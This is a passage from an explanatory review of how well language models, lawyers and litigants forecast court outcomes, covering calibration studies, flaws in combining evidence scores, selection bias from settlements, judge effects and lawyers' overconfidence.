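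These errors don't carry over to the court's real caseload. In the full test set of 1,000 cases, 89.8% ended in a violation, and Saka balanced the sample to make the results easier to interpret. Balancing hardly affects the AUROC, but it changes what every probability ought to be. If claimants with a 70% forecast won 70% of the time in the balanced sample, about 95% of similar claimants would win in the full set, where violations are about nine times as common as non-violations. A model that was perfectly calibrated for the real caseload would have greatly overestimated claimants' chances in this test. Saka's instructions may also have made calibration worse, because they told the models to use the full range from 0 to 1 and avoid clustering around 0.5, which is the honest forecast when both outcomes seem equally likely.

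The facts came from the judgments, which are public, so Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may have read the rulings in training and remembered them. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, attributes the high scores of two small local models on judgment prediction to memorised court decisions. Saka acknowledges that the models may have known the court's rulings and points out that this would only strengthen the finding that the formulas added nothing.

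### How the formulas ruined the probabilities

Saka was testing a popular proposal, which is to have a language model score each piece of evidence and combine the scores with formal rules of probability. The Bayesian rule works with odds, meaning the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none. It starts from the base rate of 89.8%, which is odds of 8.8 to 1, and then goes through the paragraphs, multiplying the running odds each time by

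(p / (1 − p)) / 8.8

where p is the paragraph's score. Dividing by 8.8 stops the rule from counting the base rate again with every paragraph. It is the right thing to do if p is the share of violations among all cases containing a paragraph like this one, because an uninformative paragraph would then score 89.8% and leave the odds unchanged.

The language models' scores were evidently on a different scale, on which an uninformative paragraph gets close to 50%. The rule counts any score below 89.8% as evidence against a violation, so a score of 56% cuts the odds of a violation to about a seventh of what they were.

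Saka shows this with a real case, in which national courts had refused a man's claim to be recognised as a child's father because he brought it too late. Opus 4.8 gave the nine paragraphs scores of 56%, 70%, 81%, 70%, 91%, 58%, 97%, 97% and 92%. Every score favours a violation, which the court had found. But the five scores below 89.8% lower the odds by more than the other four raise them. The final odds of a violation are 0.14 to 1, or a 12% chance. The plain average of the scores is 79%, and the model's own figure for the case was 70%.

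Results are worse for longer files, because each middling paragraph lowers the odds of a violation again. With about 25 paragraphs, the rule gave 96% of cases a probability of 0.000. Saka describes the error as a pull towards the majority outcome, which would be a violation, but the formula and the worked case both push towards no violation. The calibration figures fit this reading, since the combined scores are close to the Brier score and ECE of 0.50 that a forecaster would get by giving every case 0% in a sample with 50% violations.

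Even on the right scale, with 50% as neutral and the case starting from even odds, the same nine scores would give odds of about five million to one in favour of a violation. This is because the rule treats the paragraphs as independent pieces of evidence when they are parts of one story. Saka weakened each paragraph's effect according to the length of the file. With nine paragraphs, each has a third of its former effect on the logarithm of the odds, and the answer becomes 69%.

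Dempster–Shafer theory, the other rule in the combination, lets part of each paragraph's weight stay on "don't know". If two paragraphs each put 60% on a violation and 40% on "don't know", the combined weight on "don't know" is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the weight on a violation rises to 84%. After twenty such paragraphs, the weight on "don't know" is almost zero. When paragraphs conflict, the rule discards the conflicting weight and rescales the rest, which can produce near-certainty in the wrong outcome. On the full 1,000 cases, using scores from the word-counting model, Dempster–Shafer had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. It was wrong in about three quarters of the few cases where it committed to an answer, and Saka recommends removing it.

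A lawyer or developer who asks a language model to rate each piece of evidence and then multiplies the ratings will run into the same two problems, even if a spreadsheet does the arithmetic. In Saka's test, a plain average of the ratings avoided both problems and did about as well as the model's own figure for the case.

### What declining cases achieved

Saka then let the systems decline cases, using conformal prediction with separate cut-offs for violations and non-violations. A system decided a case only when its prediction set contained a single outcome, and otherwise passed it to a person. These are the results on the 200 balanced cases with a 90% target, after Saka had removed Dempster–Shafer. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

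| System | Cases decided | Errors caught by passing the case to a person | Decided cases that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, own figure | 51% | 69% | 14% |
| Opus 4.8, combined scores | 22% | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, own figure | 59% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, combined scores | 22% | 87% | 20% |
| Word counts, combined scores | 59% | 62% | 16% |

Saka considers the combined scores a success because they let fewer errors through, but they did so mostly by declining nearly four in five cases. Declining that many at random would have caught about 78% of the errors. Opus 4.8's own figure caught 69% while declining only half the cases, which suggests it was better at identifying doubtful cases. Predictions in the cases it did decide were also wrong less often.

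On all 1,000 cases, Saka tuned the system to decide only where a statistical bound kept the error rate below 5%. It decided 14% of the cases and got 96.8% of those right. Wrong decisions that no person would have checked made up 0.5% of all cases. By comparison, always answering "violation" would have been right 89.8% of the time without declining any cases. For answers of "no violation", the error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of the random splits, because there were too few such cases to set the threshold reliably. The language models scored only the 200 balanced cases, so the system appears to have relied on word counts here, and the result doesn't show what Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would achieve.

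Saka works at a company, JudicialMind, and recommends building a triage system of this kind, so the recommendation may not be impartial. However, most of the paper's findings are negative, and it mainly advises buyers to distrust vendors who advertise superior outcome prediction.

### General forecasting questions

Forecasts of general events give a little more evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions closed after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. Each model answered yes or no and then gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes.

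| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Figures below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 0.12 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 0.28 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 0.30 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 0.30 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 0.40 | 231 | 1 |

Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate. Nel also concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 reasoned the longest and had the highest error.

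The last two columns undermine much of this. A model that answers "no" should give a figure below 50, because the figure is supposed to be the chance of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50 only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer, so "no, 95" meant a 5% chance of "yes" but was scored as 95%. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have done the same on many questions. These models' reported errors reflect both poor calibration and misread figures, so comparing them with Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly followed the instruction, is unfair.

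Comparing average confidence with accuracy avoids this problem, as long as each figure is read as confidence in the answer the model gave. By that measure, every model was overconfident, Claude Opus 4.5 by about 5 points and the others by 9 to 16. Claude Opus 4.5 was also overconfident at the extremes. Of the 36 questions to which it gave less than a 10% chance of "yes", seven (19%) turned out "yes", and of the 20 to which it gave more than 90%, only 14 (70%) did.

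Newer models have since replaced all five, and questions about sports and elections are a poor guide to lawsuits. But the confusion over the number can easily arise in legal conversations. The reply "the claim will probably fail (80%)" implies a 20% chance of winning, but a client who skims it, or software that extracts the figure, could take the chance of winning to be 80%.

### Confidence about legal questions

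Some research measures models' confidence about existing law rather than their forecasts of what a court will do. Dahl and colleagues asked four models more than 200,000 questions each about decided American cases, such as who wrote an opinion or whether the court had affirmed. The results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 made the fewest factual errors, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.190, compared with 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four were overconfident, and calibration was poorer on harder questions and on cases from lower courts, which handle most people's cases.

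John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 60 scenarios about Indian contract law in early 2026 and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. All three were only 50% to 70% accurate on ten scenarios about specific performance, an order to carry out a contract, which a 2018 amendment had made much easier to obtain. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and reach a definitive verdict, which probably raised their confidence. The study doesn't report how many of each chatbot's high-confidence verdicts were right, so readers can't tell from it how far to discount a 9 out of 10.

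*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested newer systems on finding legal authority when the list of candidates left out the authority the court had relied on. Some were "decision models", built to output probabilities over a set of options. The strongest text-generating model made half as many wrong citations when paired with a decision model. The paper concludes that calibrated probabilities let a user choose how cautious a system should be, but do not make its answers correct.

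### Models without a published test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared court decisions with the win probabilities given by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The newest models with published calibration figures on court outcomes are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both tested on Saka's 200 cases.

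The calibration of commercial legal products is no better documented. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes an experiment in which CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, three platforms sold to lawyers, each received the materials of one pending Supreme Court case and simulated the decision. One case can't show whether a platform's probabilities are calibrated. A law firm could check this by recording the probability a platform gives for each new matter, with the date and exact question, and comparing the probabilities with the results once a few hundred matters have ended.

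## Systematic errors and where they come from

A law firm could use a log of a few hundred forecasts to check whether a platform's probabilities are wrong, but not to find out why. The cause matters because random error scatters forecasts above and below the true chance and largely cancels out over many cases, while systematic error pushes the forecasts for a recognisable kind of case in one direction and does not cancel out. If an insurer facing 1,000 claims of $50,000 each gets forecasts that are ten points too high on half the claims and ten too low on the rest, its total reserves will still be about right. If the forecasts are all ten points too low, its reserves will be $5 million short.

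More data of the same kind doesn't correct systematic errors, because the extra cases have the same flaw. For example, Stillwell and Harrington found that language models predicted too many ideological splits in Supreme Court cases. Many other systematic errors come from the records that developers use to build and test their systems.

### Settled cases leave no judgment

Suppose 1,000 disputes look alike on the record but differ in something it doesn't show, such as what a witness will say. Because of that difference, the claimant would have a 90% chance of winning at judgment in 500 of them and a 30% chance in the other 500, for an average of 60%. Suppose also that 90% of the strong cases settle and 40% of the weak ones do.

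| | Disputes | Settle | Reach judgment | Claimant wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 450 | 50 | 45 |
| Weak | 500 | 200 | 300 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 650 | 350 | 135 |

If claimants win 135 of 350 judgments, a predictor trained on those judgments gives everyone about a 39% chance of winning. It would look perfectly calibrated when tested on more judgments from the same court. But if stronger claims settle more often, a new claimant who doesn't know how strong her claim is has a better chance at trial, say 60%. With $100,000 at stake and $20,000 in costs, she should accept no less than $40,000, but relying on the predictor would lead her to accept $19,000.

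This is the selection effect. The 39% correctly measures how often claimants win once negotiations have failed, so it would suit a claimant about to receive judgment better than one who has just filed.

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) sets out the standard theory of which disputes go to court. It places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Each side estimates the position with some error and converts the estimate into a probability that the claimant will win. If the claimant thinks her case falls exactly on the standard, she puts her chance at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard error lower puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If both estimates are two standard errors lower still, the figures are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. If settling would save the two sides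 together a fifth of the sum at stake, the first pair goes to court and the second settles.

Courts therefore see mostly close cases, which pulls the claimants' win rate towards 50%. In the model, the rate converges to 50% as the parties' estimates become perfect, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. A predictor trained on such judgments would underestimate the chances of strong claims and overestimate those of weak ones.

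That 50% prediction has performed poorly. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee trace part of the problem to a mistaken inference by Priest and Klein, who took a trial rate of 1% to mean that 99% of cases settled. A better estimate of the settlement rate is about two thirds in the United States and 20% or less in many other countries, so real courts are far from the limit. Later models also let one side know more than the other. If a defendant knows whether he was at fault and the claimant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, defendants who expect to lose accept it and the rest fight. Claimants therefore win less often in court than they would if every case went to judgment, which is how the 39% in the example arises.

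Evidence suggests that cases that go to trial differ from those that settle, but not always in the same direction. Studdert and Mello had experts review both settled and litigated medical malpractice files, which Klerman and Lee think may be the best test of this selection. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that did not. Klerman found the reverse in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a while, judges ignored settlements and asked juries for verdicts, and the juries convicted 82% of defendants who had not settled but 37% of those who had. A predictor trained on the litigated malpractice cases would underestimate claimants' chances, while one trained on the litigated prosecutions would have overestimated prosecutors' chances.

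*Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) suggests that selection bias may sometimes vanish. The study used confidential closing statements from New York City cases in which lawyers worked for a share of the winnings. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment, counting lost cases as zero, and settlements and judgments had similar distributions. Klerman and Lee call the finding unusual, and it covers one city and one kind of fee. Still, it is a reason not to apply a standard correction for selection bias everywhere.

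Nobody can work out the size of the correction from judgments alone, because any win rate at judgment is consistent with many different mixtures of settled cases. Insurers are better placed than most to estimate it, because they keep files on the claims they settled and could have experts review a sample, as Studdert and Mello did. Another way is to choose cases for trial at random. Courts sometimes choose the first trials this way in multidistrict litigation, where one judge handles many similar suits, according to *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (2025). Verdicts in those cases would be representative of the rest if the parties didn't settle the chosen ones first.

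Lera and colleagues treat settlement as a separate outcome, but this removes only part of the problem, because the split between wins and losses still comes from cases that didn't settle. In their data, selection also continues throughout a lawsuit. Their forecasts were more uncertain on average for late filings than for early ones, but only because cases that were hard to predict from the start lasted longer. A predictor's record on newly filed cases is therefore a poor guide to its record on three-year-old cases.

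### Records with only one kind of ending

The problem is most extreme when one outcome is missing from the data. The public collections of Chinese criminal cases used in much of this research contain only convictions. A classifier that fits them perfectly will never predict an acquittal, and recalibration can't help because the data contain no acquittals.

Researchers first tried to supply the missing innocent cases. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) added 462 innocent defendants, whom two law graduates had picked out from prosecutors' decisions not to proceed. In *Beyond Guilt* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite convictions as innocent cases. For example, a man who had illegally felled more than ten cubic metres of timber, the minimum for the crime, might fell only three in the rewritten version. Legal annotators then checked and corrected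 samples. On an even mix of guilty and innocent cases, the best legal language models of the time scored an F1 below 0.3 out of 1.

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that the text is one-sided too, because the facts in a criminal judgment largely follow the prosecution's account even when the court acquits. They collected 3,412 real acquittals from South Korean courts and used them to test a model trained on the rewritten Chinese cases. The model wrongly predicted convictions for 82.93% of the defendants.

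Their remedy has one language model play both judge and defence lawyer. The judge role considers whether the act meets the definition of the crime, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, then whether the defendant was responsible for his actions. At each stage it gives a provisional ruling, the lawyer role argues against it, and the judge role rules again. One ruling for the defence is enough to acquit. This cut the rate of wrongful convictions to 16.69%.

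The drop is less impressive than it looks. A system that acquitted everyone would have scored 0% on a collection of acquittals, and the model that did so badly had learned from another country's cases. Jeong and Lee's test on equal numbers of guilty and innocent Chinese defendants, the innocent ones being rewritten convictions, shows the cost:

| Method | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
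|---|---|---|
| Plain question to the model | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Structured facts and three stages | 53.2% | 3.9% |
| The same, with the lawyer role | 10.7% | 33.9% |

Adding the lawyer reduced total errors on this balanced test from about 29% to 22%. But if only 20 of every 1,000 defendants were innocent, the version without the lawyer would make about 49 errors and the version with it about 335, nearly all of them acquittals of guilty people. Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper", because it moves the line between guilty and not guilty.

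The first row is also a surprise. Given a plain question, the model convicted 29.6% of the innocent and 29.6% of the guilty. It couldn't tell them apart, and it leaned towards acquittal. So the lean towards guilt comes from particular training data and instructions, and isn't a fixed trait of language models. (These were small models from 2024.)

Raising the threshold for predicting a conviction makes sense for anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, but it is unsuitable for a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty. She needs to know how often courts acquit people in her position, and a system instructed to look for doubt may well give her false hope.

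### Who the judge is

Whether a predictor should know the judge's identity depends on how much judges differ. *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) reports on about half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges. The judges receive their cases at random, so differences between them don't simply reflect different cases. They granted about 35% of applications, so always predicting refusal would be right about 65% of the time.

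| Information used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 71% | 0.74 |
| Judge and applicant's nationality | 76% | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality and date the case opened | 78% | 0.84 |
| Everything known when the case closed | 82% | 0.88 |

A forecast made before anyone had heard the applicant was nearly as accurate as one made at the end. Chen found that the most predictable judges almost always granted or almost always refused.

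*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) found a similar effect in 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but gives them no weights. Models trained on a single judge's rulings reached F1 scores as high as 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as much data, but they did not transfer well to other judges. The top score probably overstates how well the method works, because children went to the mother in 67% of rulings, and a judge who nearly always chooses the mother is easy to predict. The facts given to the models also came from the rulings, so each model could pick up its judge's writing style.

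These results seem to conflict with those of Lera and colleagues, whose forecasts improved little when the judge's identity was added. The most likely explanation is that asylum and custody law give judges unusually wide discretion. In ordinary civil suits, the outcomes of similar earlier cases may also already reflect much of the judge's influence, as Lera and colleagues suggest.

A predictor that ignores which judge hears a case makes systematic errors when judges differ a lot. If one judge grants 60% of applications and another grants 10%, and they hear equal numbers, a predictor that gives everyone 35% is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 25 percentage points for every applicant.

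Using the judge's identity as an input creates other errors, partly because there may be too few cases per judge to estimate a reliable rate. A judge who has granted three of nine motions could plausibly have a long-run grant rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Alexander warns that lawyers' identities can mislead too. If a lawyer accepts only strong claims and wins 80% of them, a predictor may attribute the wins to her rather than to the claims. A claimant with a weak case might then hire her because of a forecast based on other clients' stronger claims.

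Some of the factors that make judges predictable should not influence their decisions. Asylum applicants without a lawyer were 3.7 percentage points more likely to succeed the day after a win by the football team that Chen matched to the court. The effect almost disappeared for applicants with a lawyer. Applicants would want a forecast to include anything that affects the decision, but a court that used the same forecast as a guide to the right answer would repeat its own errors.

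### Groups hidden in the average

Suppose a predictor gives 200 claimants an 80% chance of winning, and 160 of them win. The predictor is calibrated for the 200 as a whole, but half of them may belong to a group that wins 90% of the time and the other half to a group that wins 70%. If $100,000 is at stake and going to trial costs $20,000, a claimant in the second group who relies on the prediction will hold out for a $60,000 settlement when she should accept anything above $50,000. Only a calibration check within each group would reveal this error.

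People without a lawyer are one such group. In Chen's asylum data, applicants with a lawyer were about 19 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for the judge and characteristics of the applicant. Some of that gap may exist because lawyers choose stronger cases. Even so, a forecast that ignores representation will be too high for people without a lawyer, who are also the least able to notice the error.

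Researchers have studied group differences more closely in criminal risk scores, which estimate outcomes such as the chance of reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this work in *Man and Machine*. Tools that ignore gender can overestimate women's risk, because women reoffend less than men with the same record. The scores use age but not race, and because black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, age can introduce a racial difference. Very few of the validation studies report calibration figures, let alone separate ones for each group. Accuracy can also vary by place. Lera and colleagues' model was seven points less accurate in states it hadn't trained on.

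Calibration within groups can conflict with other ideas of fairness. For example, a predictor might give each of 100 companies and 100 individuals who sue a forecast of either 80% or 20%.

| | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Given 80% | 75, of whom 60 won | 25, of whom 20 won |
| Given 20% | 25, of whom 5 won | 75, of whom 15 won |
| Winners who had been given 20% | 5 of 65 (8%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
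| Losers who had been given 80% | 15 of 35 (43%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

Both forecasts are exactly right for both groups. Yet a law firm that accepted only claimants with an 80% forecast would turn away 43% of the individuals who would have won and only 8% of the companies that would have won.

A theorem shows that no cleverer design can avoid this. Let b be a group's base rate, w the average forecast among those who go on to win, and l the average among those who go on to lose. If the forecasts are calibrated within the group, their overall average must equal the base rate:

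b × w + (1 − b) × l = b

Solving for b gives

b = l / (1 − w + l)

So w and l determine the base rate, and two groups with the same w and the same l must win equally often. If their base rates differ, a predictor that is calibrated for both groups must treat the eventual winners, the eventual losers, or both differently across the groups. The only exception is a perfect predictor, with w = 1 and l = 0, for which the fraction is 0/0 and does not determine the base rate.

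Which measure should take priority depends on the use. A client comparing a settlement offer with a trial needs a probability that is accurate for people like her, so calibration within groups should come first. A legal aid office rationing its help has good reason to care about the people it turns away who would have won. It could lower its threshold for the group in which this happens more often, without changing anyone's forecast.

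### Wrong outcomes in the data

Courts keep outcome codes for administrative purposes, and Lera and colleagues note that these are frequently wrong. When clerks are equally likely to miscode a win or a loss, the errors pull forecasts towards 50%. If one in ten outcomes is recorded in reverse, claims that win 90% of the time appear to win 82%, and claims that win 30% appear to win 34%.

One-sided mistakes do more damage than mistakes that go in both directions, because they shift every forecast the same way. The most common is probably recording a private settlement as a dismissal. Lera and colleagues had to count these settlements as losses, even though they read outcomes directly from the filings.

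Reading the docket corrects some errors. Vacek, Teo and colleagues, in *Litigation Analytics*, built software that extracts each party's outcome from millions of federal dockets, far too many to label by hand. Some evidence suggests that wrong codes don't always matter. The study of multidistrict litigation tested whether techniques such as test trials change the chance of settlement, and found similar results using the official codes and using outcomes drawn from dockets.

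A comparison between two sets of cases can still be valid if coding errors are about equally common in both. But a win probability depends on the overall win rate. If clerks fail to record a tenth of all wins, the forecast will be too low, even if they make that error consistently.

### Drift and feedback

Even accurate records go out of date. Chen describes an asylum model that predicted each year's cases using only decisions from before that year. Its performance dropped sharply in the mid-2000s, and 40% of its mistakes came from Congolese applicants in one city's court in a single year. The Second Congo War had ended in 2003, so the model was probably applying patterns from the war years to later cases. The overall performance figure did not show how many of the mistakes concerned one group, which became clear only when the mistakes were broken down.

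Using only recent cases reduces error from drift but leaves fewer cases to learn from, so random error grows. Win rates can also fail to reflect changes in the law. Chen points out that when precedent becomes more favourable to claimants, lawyers may start to bring weaker cases, so the win rate can stay the same even though any given claim has become stronger. A predictor that relies on the win rate will then underestimate that claim's chance of success.

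Forecasts can themselves change which claims reach court. Suppose claims of some new type would win 40% of the time, but the first few went badly and a predictor gives them a 15% chance. Law firms that reject anything below 30% stop bringing them, so no new judgments arrive to correct the estimate. If the predictor had given them 60%, firms would have brought the claims, lost more often than they expected, and produced the data to correct it. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, so a widely used predictor should drift towards pessimism about unusual claims.

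Alexander calls the wider danger legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's outputs become its inputs. Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California case in which a woman sought child support from her former female partner for twins conceived during their relationship. The statute referred to mothers and fathers, and no earlier case had decided the point. The court reasoned by analogy from several dissimilar cases and ruled for her. Alexander doubts that any predictor would have given the claim much chance, and a lawyer who relied on one might never have filed it.

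Alexander's evidence that lawyers behave this way predates the software. In 2014 and 2015 she and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were moving from discrimination claims, which they thought hard to win, to claims for unpaid wages. Even people with good discrimination claims struggled to find a lawyer. Forecasts could entrench that pattern, but she also describes two ways they could weaken it. A firm with a reliable supply of safe cases can afford some risky ones, and a forecast might reveal a neglected type of claim that wins more often than lawyers assume. It is not yet known which effect is stronger.

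She proposes that firms never refuse a client based on a forecast alone, and that government agencies bring the kinds of case that private lawyers drop. Both would keep unusual claims coming before judges, which is also necessary for correcting a predictor. Her technical proposal is to overtrain predictors on novel claims that succeeded, but this would raise the forecasts for novel claims above their real success rate. A firm could therefore use such a system to flag files for a second look but shouldn't quote its figures to a client as win probabilities.

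## How well lawyers, litigants and crowds predict

A client who doesn't consult an AI predictor still acts on a forecast, either her lawyer's or her own. A flawed predictor may be worth using if it is better than that forecast, so evaluators have to compare its errors with the errors people make.

### Lawyers' chances of reaching their own goals

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American trial lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and gave the chance, from 0 to 100%, of getting that result or better. The lawyers put their chances at 64% on average, and when the cases were over, 57% of them had got that result or better.

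Lawyers who put their chance of success at 45% or less were too pessimistic. These 65 lawyers gave an average forecast of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Lawyers who gave between 46% and 65% were about right. Above 65%, lawyers were too confident, and the error grew with their confidence. Among lawyers in civil cases who put their chance at roughly 75% or more, the average forecast was 81% and the success rate was 63%.

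The lawyers' expected calibration error (ECE), estimated from these figures, is about 13 points. The least confident group made up 13.5% of the sample and was 21 points too low, which adds 2.8 points. The sample as a whole was still 7.5 points too high, so the other lawyers must add at least 10.3. A perfectly calibrated sample of the same size would have an ECE of about 4 points by chance.

The overconfidence was greatest among lawyers who represented claimants:

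| Lawyer for | Cases | Average stated chance | Reached the goal | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claimant | 182 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 13.5 |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65.1% | 62.6% | 2.5 |
| Prosecution | 79 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 5.7 |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50.1% | 43.7% | 6.4 |

The lawyers estimated their chances of meeting goals they had chosen themselves, and 59% of the cases settled, so the estimates aren't win probabilities in the usual sense. A lawyer who aimed low would look better calibrated than one who aimed high. The sample also lacks slow cases. The researchers interviewed 859 lawyers at the start but dropped 331 of their cases because the trial date had slipped past the end of the study.

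Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as those with less. One reason may be that lawyers remember some missed goals as successes and so see no reason to lower their next forecast. In the follow-up interviews, which didn't remind them of what they had first said, 66% claimed to have reached their goal. Of the 208 who had missed it, two thirds were pleased with the result.

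As a remedy, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked some of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail before estimating their chance of success. Those lawyers gave the same average estimate as the others, 64.3%.

### Refusing an offer and doing worse

Settlement offers give a more indirect view of how well people predict. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, collected 2,054 California civil cases from 2002 to 2005 in which the two sides had failed to settle and a judge, jury or arbitrator had decided the matter. They counted a "decision error" whenever a party had refused an offer that was as good as the eventual result or better. The published results cover 2,043 of the cases:

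| | Share of cases | Defendant's average last offer | Claimant's average last demand | Average award | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant erred | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 | $43,100 |
| Defendant erred | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 | $1,140,000 |
| Neither erred | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 | none |

Claimants erred two and a half times as often as defendants, but a defendant's error cost 26 times as much. Three earlier studies of California cases found similar rates, with claimants erring in 56% to 65% of cases and defendants in 23% to 26%.

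A sensible refusal can easily count as an error, so the 61% is not proof that claimants and their lawyers forecast badly. Suppose a claimant has a one-in-five chance of winning $1 million, would spend $100,000 on the trial, and refuses an offer of $50,000. Going to trial would net her $100,000 on average, so refusing is reasonable if she can bear the risk. Her refusal would still count as an error four times out of five.

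The "cost of error" also leaves out what the parties gained by refusing the last offer or demand. Weighting the three rows of the table by their shares gives an average award of about $536,000, an average last offer of about $112,000 and an average last demand of about $667,000. Before legal costs, claimants as a group got almost five times what they had turned down, and defendants as a group paid about a fifth less than the demands they had refused. Although a few very large awards dominate these averages, they show that refusing the other side's last figure wasn't generally a mistake for either group. By going to trial, the two sides lost the chance to agree on a sum in between and save the costs.

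The error rates mostly follow the win rates for each type of case. Claimants won 19.5% of the medical malpractice cases and erred in 80.8%, whereas they won 62.6% of the contract cases and erred in 44.3%. Kiser and colleagues found that the type of case, the kind of decision-maker and the use of formal settlement offers predicted errors. They dropped the lawyers' experience, law school and firm size from their final models.

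Some parties also want things that the measure does not count. The mediator Trueman notes that many of the lawyers who made "bad" decisions by this standard would try the same cases again, because they define success differently. The sample also contains only failed negotiations, and Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may explain nothing about cases that settled.

Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished 1998 manuscript by three of the researchers who wrote *Insightful or Wishful*. In the manuscript, lawyers working for a contingency fee were as confident as other lawyers but won 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. These lawyers lose their own money when they misjudge a claim, so a financial stake doesn't seem to be enough to make a forecast accurate.

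### One file, two forecasts

Field studies can't easily show why lawyers are overconfident. Perhaps representing a client distorts their judgment, or perhaps optimists take on weak cases. Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants to a side.

The economists George Loewenstein and Linda Babcock and their colleagues ran the best-known series of experiments, and McAdams (1998) describes the first two. In 1993 they gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real road accident case. One student played the claimant and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge who had read the file would award. Claimants guessed $14,527 more than defendants on average, although both knew they had read the same pages. Their ideas of a fair settlement differed even more, by $17,709.

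The second experiment, in 1995, varied only whether students learned their role before or after reading the file. When they learned it before, 72% of the pairs settled. When they learned it after, 94% settled, and the two sides' predictions no longer differed. The distortion therefore seems to happen during reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

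A chatbot may therefore not give a neutral view of a case, even if it has no stake in the outcome. A claimant's lawyer who summarises the file for it will probably emphasise the points that struck her as important, which are the ones that favour her client. Uploading the documents themselves, including the other side's, would avoid at least this part of the problem.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tested a remedy for this bias. They gave the accident file to 49 pairs of business students and rewarded those whose guess came close to the judge's real award of $30,560. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. After reading the file, half the students received a note explaining that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and asking them to list theirs.

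| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The guesses of pairs that never settled differed by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 for pairs that settled. Late in the half hour, the two sides had few fees left to save by settling, so a gap that large left no amount that both would accept.

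A warning alone had no effect. In earlier work, the researchers told students about the bias, and the students expected their opponents to have it but thought themselves immune.

Listing weaknesses helped business students with an invented stake but not lawyers with real clients. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest this is because lawyers are more deeply invested in their own cases. The two studies also measured different things. The laboratory study measured the gap between the two sides, while the field study measured the gap between forecasts and outcomes.

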